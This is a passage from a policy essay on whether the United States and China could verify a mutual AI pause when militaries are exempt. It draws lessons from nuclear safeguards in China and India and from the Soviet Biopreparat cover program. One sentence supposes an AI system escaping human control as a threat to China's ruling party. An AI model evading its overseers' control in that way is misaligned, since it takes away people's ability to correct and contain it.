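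Amodei (2026) takes a middle position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei still wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomes the new channel for reporting incidents. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to a narrower treaty banning the use of AI in making biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz objected to the "even", and to the assumption that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Still, the example fits the decision rule well, because a country would gain little by secretly helping terrorists make a pathogen, so its rival would have less to fear from being deceived.

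Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A longer lead would reduce the damage a hidden program could do before the United States noticed, so Washington could accept more uncertainty. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei worried that if the two countries were evenly matched and neither had strong evidence of danger, both would have good reasons to keep developing AI.

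A US lead in AI that reassures Washington gives Beijing a reason to refuse a pause. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might well get China to negotiate, but a government that signs under pressure also has more reason to keep a hidden program in reserve.

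### Agreements that need little trust

Other analysts see more room for agreement, mostly because they start with measures that would do little harm if China cheated. The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need to understand the danger but do not need to trust each other. Its proposals for the September talks included an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing and a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might publish some of this research even if China did not, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. In the decision rule, *l* is then close to zero, so publishing makes sense at almost any level of suspicion. This is a strong argument for publishing safety research, but it does not show that the United States could accept an unverified slowdown,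 which the Center does not propose.

The report also suggests why Beijing might want to talk. An AI that escaped control could threaten the party's rule, and the party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American company than from a Chinese one, which it believes it can manage. If this is right, Beijing has a reason to slow foreign laboratories but little reason to stop the PLA.

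Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment put more emphasis on verification. In his discussion with Leicht, Scott Singer calls verification tools "essential" where trust is scarce, but warns that the science is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment argued that both countries would gain from sharing advances in AI testing, some of which may come from China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them. That would give a future president a better choice than trusting Beijing or refusing to deal with it.

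The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either", a fair summary of the moderate view in Washington that autumn. McGuire takes a tougher position in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, favoring narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. McGuire led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

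The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the United States and China discuss military AI directly. It notes that if China walked out or used the talks for propaganda, the United States would look responsible and China would look stubborn. The talks would therefore be useful even if Beijing had no intention of making a deal. Negotiators could also ask about classified programs, and even an evasive answer would be informative.

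Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for China. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead would allow. The pause would gain time and "signal seriousness to China" while the United States tried hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If Beijing proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a long explainer on the forum LessWrong, uses game theory to argue that a unilateral slowdown does not work. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Lifland wants the first pause mainly as a way to get a joint one.

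A signal is persuasive only if an insincere government would be unlikely to send it. An American pause would be persuasive evidence about the companies, because they would lose a lot of money and their investors would complain loudly. It would be much weaker evidence about the Pentagon. A Chinese analyst who saw OpenAI and Anthropic stop training would still want to know what was running on classified American computers.

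### American secrecy seen from Beijing

Chinese commentators already doubt that American restraint would be genuine. In the Global Times article by Qi, the trade researcher Zhou Mi complains that Americans always expect other countries to treat them the way they would treat those countries. The remark applies to both governments, since officials who run secret programs tend to assume that their rivals do too.

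*America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials suspicious of deals that could slow its development or keep it in second place. Some in China also worry that requests to share safety data are a trick to learn China's technical secrets. An inspection of a PLA data center would raise the same worry much more strongly.

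Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post setting out what it wanted Washington to do first. According to the Center for American Progress, which translates part of the post, the United States had to prove that any rules were equally effective against its own companies. It should investigate companies such as Anthropic, disclose how they decide which capabilities are dangerous, and submit them to outside audits. The think tank replies that much of this is already happening. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Neither the demands nor the reply covers the American military, so a Chinese official would learn nothing new about the Pentagon even if Washington met every demand.

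Washington has made this doubt worse by keeping its own review of frontier models confidential. An executive order of June 2, 2026, provides for classified benchmarks of AI models, according to AGORA's summary of the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also led to a voluntary framework for companies, which the administration has not published. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, objects to "a confidential process where the federal government obtains priority access" to frontier models. The administration has a defensive reason for wanting early access, since a model that finds software flaws can help agencies fix them. But if American companies agreed to stop releasing new models, a Chinese analyst could reasonably suspect that American agencies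 would still receive them.

The Pentagon's use of commercial models is more open than the PLA's. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, but Leicht and Singer still describe American AI companies as "central collaborators" in national security. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on adopting AI across the national security agencies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use the technology. An administration that publicly orders its forces to adopt AI faster would have trouble convincing Beijing that those forces would join a slowdown.

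Shultz argues that only the United States currently relies on AI for military dominance, and cites Anthropic's work with the Pentagon and the defense contractor Palantir during the war with Iran. That claim is too strong, because outsiders know little about the PLA's systems. Shultz also reports that in June 2026 Amodei said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used Claude, or whether Claude had played any part in a strike that killed about 120 children at an Iranian school. If an American developer cannot see what the military does with its model, foreign observers are even less likely to see it.

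A hidden American program would be more likely to leave traces than a Chinese one, because Congress approves American defense spending, reporters cover disputes between companies and the Pentagon, and former employees speak fairly freely. If a year passed without such traces, Beijing would therefore have better evidence than Washington that its rival had no hidden program. But a Chinese analyst would probably start with a higher estimate of the chance that the rival had one, because the United States has more chips, better models and an announced policy of using them for defense.

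### Military exemptions in Western rules

A Chinese pause that left out the PLA would follow common international practice. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Under Article 2, this exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. A system that also has civilian uses remains subject to the act for those uses. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, much as China's 2023 measures do.

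The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which the United States and the European Union have signed, treats defense differently from other national security activities. Article 3 excludes national defense entirely. For other national security activities, such as intelligence work, each country may choose not to apply the convention, provided that the activities still respect international law and democratic institutions.

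American state laws on frontier AI regulate companies. California's law places basic duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and stricter ones on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". Even without that exclusion, a state could not control how the Pentagon trains models, because federal law prevails over state law.

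The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force, even over companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An audit of a company's controls might cover its military contracts, but it would not show how the Pentagon's own laboratories were using their computers.

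These exemptions make it harder for Western governments to treat a Chinese exemption as proof of bad faith. Governments routinely leave defense out of AI rules without planning to deceive anyone, so a Chinese order that did not mention the PLA would be only weak evidence of a hidden program. But the European rules are meant to protect consumers and citizens, and they can do much of that without covering the army. A pause meant to slow a military competition, or to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, loses a large part of its purpose if the armies continue their own AI work.

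If Beijing openly exempted the PLA, Washington would have less to guess about. It could assume that China had a military program, keep one of its own, and decide whether slower commercial development was still worth having. A pause with this exemption would achieve much less than a full pause, but it might last longer than a promise that neither side believed.

### The 2024 nuclear statement

The United States and China have made one notable promise about military AI, but neither can check whether the other is keeping it. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their statement did not define human control, and it provided for no inspections, reports or penalties.

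A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would be extremely hard to verify. A foreign inspector could not tell from a missile silo whether an officer or a computer program controlled the launch, and neither country would let the other examine its nuclear command system. Even full access might not be enough, because a president who has five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control but may have little real choice.

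The promise is still fairly believable because neither side has much reason to break it. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Chinese leaders keep tight personal control over the armed forces and are unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. The main reason to break the promise would be fear of a surprise attack that killed the leadership before it could respond, but both countries have other ways to guard against that, such as missile submarines.

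*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, proposes building on the statement with an official dialogue about military uses of AI. The pledge that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen moves in this direction, but it would be harder to keep. Human approval takes time, and a commander whose drones are losing to faster ones has a strong reason to skip it. A secret training program would be even more tempting, because a government could run one for years without having to use it and could hope to come out of the pause ahead.

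## What happened when earlier limits covered only civilian facilities

For decades, governments have accepted limits on civilian nuclear plants while exempting their weapons plants. China did so in 1988 and India in 2006, and both kept building warheads. Their rivals mostly expected that, but argued over whether the civilian plants were helping the military ones. A Chinese AI pause that exempted the PLA would raise the same suspicion.

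### Inspections on sites the state chooses

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that this difference would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore offered to admit inspectors to their own civilian plants. All five states now have "voluntary offer" agreements. The IAEA explains that under these agreements the state offers facilities and the agency applies safeguards at the ones it selects.

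China was the last of the five to make an offer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, its delegate told the agency's annual conference in September 1985 that China would open "some of its civilian nuclear installations" at "an appropriate time", but did not say which ones. The IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988* with China took effect a year later.

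In 2022 the agency had safeguards at one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation counted 57 power reactors operating in China by October 2025. The 2022 list for the United States had only one site, a storage facility. The agency concluded that nuclear material at the selected sites in all five countries had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards through the permitted procedure, and it recorded no such withdrawals that year. This conclusion is probably correct, but in China it applies only to the one reactor and the enrichment plant.

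The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's nuclear arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in January 2022 to about 600 in January 2025. This growth did not violate the safeguards agreement, and few people blamed the inspections, which were meant to spread a commercial burden more fairly and which nobody had expected to limit the arsenal. An AI pause could likewise achieve its aim without limiting either military if Washington and Beijing only wanted to stop their companies from racing each other. It would cause more trouble if either government presented it as restraint on its armed forces.

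### India's fourteen reactors

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its 1974 nuclear test most suppliers gradually stopped selling it nuclear fuel and technology. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this isolation. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.

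Separating India's civilian and military nuclear programs was difficult because they had developed together. The weapons program was "an offshoot" of research on nuclear power and "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", according to *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Under the plan, safeguards would cover 14 of the 22 power reactors India had in operation or under construction by 2014, raising the covered share of capacity from 19 to 65 percent. Only eight of the 14 were new commitments, since four already had safeguards and Russia's contract required them for two more.

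India kept eight power reactors out of the plan, along with two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It also kept the "sole right" to decide which future reactors were civilian. It would leave a plant off the civilian list if it was inside a larger military site, even if the plant did no military work.

Two old research reactors stood at such a site, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai. India promised to shut one, CIRUS, in 2010 and to move the other's fuel core somewhere inspectors could see it. In *Suo-Motu Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh*, Singh (2006) told parliament that India preferred this to "intrusive inspections" at the center. Beijing might likewise prefer closing or moving a civilian computing cluster to letting foreigners into a site it shared with the army.

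### The freed-uranium argument

The main criticism of the deal was that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) estimated in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* that India then needed about 430 tonnes of its own uranium a year for power reactors, 35 for the two reactors that made weapons plutonium and 10 for enrichment. India mined less than 300 tonnes a year and made up the difference from an old stockpile, which they expected to run out by 2007. Under the deal, India could import about 300 tonnes a year for ten reactors, the eight newly open to inspectors and two older ones that already had safeguards but ran on Indian uranium.

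| Domestic uranium, tonnes a year | 2006 | After 2014, with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mined | Under 300 | 450–500, if new mines opened |
| Needed | About 475 | About 380 |
| Balance | Shortfall of about 175 | Surplus of 70–120 |

India could turn the surplus into weapons material by changing how it ran an uninspected power reactor. Operators normally leave fuel in the reactor long enough to get plenty of energy from it, but this also builds up a form of plutonium that makes a bomb harder to design. If they replaced the fuel seven times as often, each tonne would yield about 0.9 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The surplus would then produce

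70 × 0.9 ≈ 63 kg to 120 × 0.9 ≈ 108 kg a year,

close to the range of 60 to 100 kilograms that Mian and colleagues give. They assume 5 kilograms per warhead, so this would be enough for 12 to 20 extra warheads a year, on top of the six or so that India's two dedicated reactors could supply.

They calculated that India's larger breeder reactor could make about 130 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, but they didn't blame this on the deal because India would have kept the reactor closed to inspectors even without it. The separation plan would cut the yearly output of lower-grade plutonium from uninspected reactors by about 40 percent.

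The well-known Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had already recommended what the critics feared. In December 2005 he argued that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and save its own uranium for weapons.

The Bush administration replied that India's weapons program did not need the help. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told a House committee that the deal "does not constrain" the program but does not "enhance India's capability to build nuclear weapons" either (Sidoti 2006, *Rice Faces Congress on India Nuclear Plan*). Tellis (2006), who had advised the State Department on the deal, made the same case in *Atoms for War*, calculating that the two weapons reactors used only 31 to 38 tonnes of uranium a year, against 478 for the power reactors. India had around 78,000 tonnes in the ground. It was short of uranium because it had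 too few mines and mills, a problem it was already fixing. Tellis also noted that India was making less weapons plutonium than its plants allowed, apparently by choice.

Tellis added that almost any trade frees some resource for other uses. Selling India oil or cleaner coal technology would also reduce its need to burn uranium for electricity, yet nobody would call those sales help with building a bomb.

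The two calculations agree closely on how little uranium the existing weapons program used, but differ on what a much larger program would need. Running one power reactor for weapons would take about 190 extra tonnes a year. India did not have that uranium in 2006, and could not use its underground reserves until it mined them. It could have diverted uranium from its other power stations, leaving them short of fuel. Imports let India avoid that shortage, so the deal made a large expansion easier, but it did not give India a reason to want one.

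Singh promised parliament that there would be "no capping of our strategic programme" and that India would have enough fissile material for its future needs, but this did little to calm the critics.

### What India did with its uranium

The countries that control nuclear exports lifted their restrictions on India in September 2008. India now imports about 800 tonnes of uranium a year for 14 reactors under safeguards, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank. The expansion the critics feared does not seem to have happened. An extra 60 to 100 kilograms of plutonium a year from 2015 to 2025 would have added 660 to 1,100 kilograms, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page on India puts the whole weapon-grade stockpile at about 700 kilograms, give or take 160.

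This evidence is good but not conclusive. The panel attributes all of the plutonium to the two dedicated reactors, so its estimate would not include any that India secretly made in a power reactor. Mian and colleagues put the stockpile at about 500 kilograms in 2006, but the difference between the two estimates is a poor measure of growth because they may assume different operating histories.

A 2005 estimate put India's arsenal at 40 to 50 warheads, and India may now have assembled as many as 190, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). At about 4 kilograms each, 190 warheads would take 760 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what the two dedicated reactors have probably made. India could therefore have built this arsenal without using its power reactors. According to the article, the number of launchers will probably limit how many more warheads India builds.

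Pakistan based its response on how much weapons material India could make. Its nuclear command said in 2006 that the deal would let India make a lot of it in uninspected reactors, and that Pakistan would maintain its deterrent accordingly. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end production of weapons material, arguing that the treaty would lock in India's advantage.

The uninspected plutonium also led to some enormous estimates. In 2014 the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed credited India with up to 1,000 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 15 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, as the Carnegie Endowment recounted in 2016. Dividing each by the amount needed for a bomb gives

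1,000 ÷ 4 + 2,000 ÷ 50 + 15,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 2,165 weapons.

The newspaper Dawn reported that India had enough material for 2,000 nuclear weapons. Nearly nine tenths of that total comes from reactor-grade plutonium, which India wants as fuel for its breeder reactors and has mostly not turned into weapons. Counting every uninspected Chinese chip as a military chip would similarly exaggerate the PLA's computing power.

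### China's missing plutonium reports

China used to report its civilian plutonium publicly. In 1997 it was one of nine countries that notified the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of their plutonium policies, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States*, and it later submitted yearly figures for its civilian stock. These declarations were voluntary and gave inspectors no right to check them. China declared a stock of 13.8 kilograms as of the end of 2010 and 40.9 kilograms as of the end of 2016. By March 2, 2026, it had submitted nothing for 2017 through 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

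The missing reports may have attracted notice largely because China began building a fast breeder reactor, the CFR-600, on an island off Fujian in 2017, with a second to follow. A breeder can have a "blanket" of uranium around its core, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium suitable for weapons. If output scales with reactor size from the smaller Indian breeder that Mian and colleagues studied, the CFR-600 would make roughly 160 kilograms of this plutonium a year, enough for 40 warheads at 4 kilograms each. China would also need a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium.

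The amount matters because China's military plutonium stock is fairly small. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that China has about 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 0.6, which would be enough for 575 to 875 warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would take about 4 tonnes.

The Pentagon judged in its 2023 report on China's military that Beijing would probably use the new reactors to make plutonium for weapons, despite calling them peaceful. American intelligence officials forecast that plutonium from the CFR-600 could help China increase its warheads up to fourfold in 12 years, according to The Japan Times (2023). The Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute also concluded that both reactors could supply the arsenal, according to The Washington Times (2024).

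Independent analysts were more divided. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear specialist at the UN's disarmament research institute, told The Japan Times that the program could well be "purely civilian", but was nervous that the reports had ended. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation estimated that China could use civilian plants to make enough material for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if it ignored the political risks.

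China says that the CFR-600 is strictly civilian. Russia, which helped build it, attached peaceful-use conditions to at least the first reactor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*. The institute doubts that Russia would notice a violation or risk its wider nuclear business with China to punish one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in April 2026 that China had always exercised "the utmost restraint" in the size of its arsenal, but Beijing does not appear to have publicly explained why it stopped reporting.

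A missing report is weak evidence by itself. The United States did not file one for 2023, which caused no comparable alarm. It filed again for 2024 and has long had much more plutonium than its weapons need. China stayed silent while it built breeder reactors and expanded its arsenal, so foreigners had reason to connect the three. If Beijing voluntarily reported its companies' computing during an AI pause and then stopped without explanation, Washington would probably assume the worst, even if the reason was bureaucratic.

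### A civilian name for military work

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons with no exemption for militaries, but it allowed work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes. The Soviet Union signed it while beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

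Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, which was founded in 1973 or 1974 and passed for a civilian drug and vaccine company. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on the weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

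The cover was partly true. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. A foreigner who found one of its scientists working on a vaccine would have seen real vaccine work but learned very little about the organization. Even its managers lacked the clearance to know about the highest-level decisions, according to a paper from the National Defense University, so even a willing manager could not have given a full account of the program.

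Western governments had suspected a violation since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned much more about the civilian side after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989. The public learned the full extent of the program only in the 1990s. By then it had violated the convention for nearly two decades.

Extending an AI pause to the PLA would not prevent this kind of cheating. If the pause allowed large training runs for medicine, for example, a hospital research institute could train a model on protein structures and let a weapons laboratory use it. The institute's director might know only about the medical work and could honestly tell inspectors that it had no military projects.

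### Where AI differs from nuclear material

A nuclear plant's operator records how much plutonium arrives and leaves, inspectors measure what remains, and an unexplained shortfall suggests that someone has taken some. This method does not work on an AI model, because a company such as DeepSeek could give the army a copy and keep the original, and inspectors would find nothing missing even if they checked its files every week.

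Copying also means that the freed-uranium argument does not apply to AI models. Four kilograms of plutonium can go into only one warhead, and a tonne of uranium that India puts in a power station is not available for a weapons reactor. Civilian and military users can each have a copy of the same model, so taking it away from civilians leaves no more of it for the army. The argument still applies to chips, which a pause could free for classified work.

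A limit on civilian AI can also hold back a military in a way that safeguards on India's power stations did not. PLA units adapt models that companies build, so they benefit whenever the companies improve them. India's weapons plutonium came mostly from two dedicated reactors, which worked no better when its power stations improved.

Converting a civilian reactor to weapons use takes time and equipment. India would have had to change the fuel seven times as often, separate the plutonium in a chemical plant and shape it into metal parts. The mix of plutonium in the used fuel would also have shown roughly how long it spent in the reactor. A chip used to recommend videos can train a military model later the same day without any conversion, and there is no record of the change unless someone has arranged to keep one.

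Proposals for AI inspection concentrate on chips because chips can be counted, but a rival learns less from a count of chips than from a weight of plutonium. When China declared 40.9 kilograms of plutonium, anyone could work out that it was enough for about ten warheads, and it will still be enough for about ten in 50 years. A chip count can't be converted into military power this way, because the same cluster might produce an excellent hacking model or a useless one, and better training methods let it do more each year.

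Plutonium also stays useful much longer than an AI model. A government that secretly made plutonium for a year could store it for centuries. If rivals kept improving their models, a secret model would lose much of its value within a year or two, so the government would have to keep training and risking discovery. A joint pause that stopped the rivals too would remove that need.
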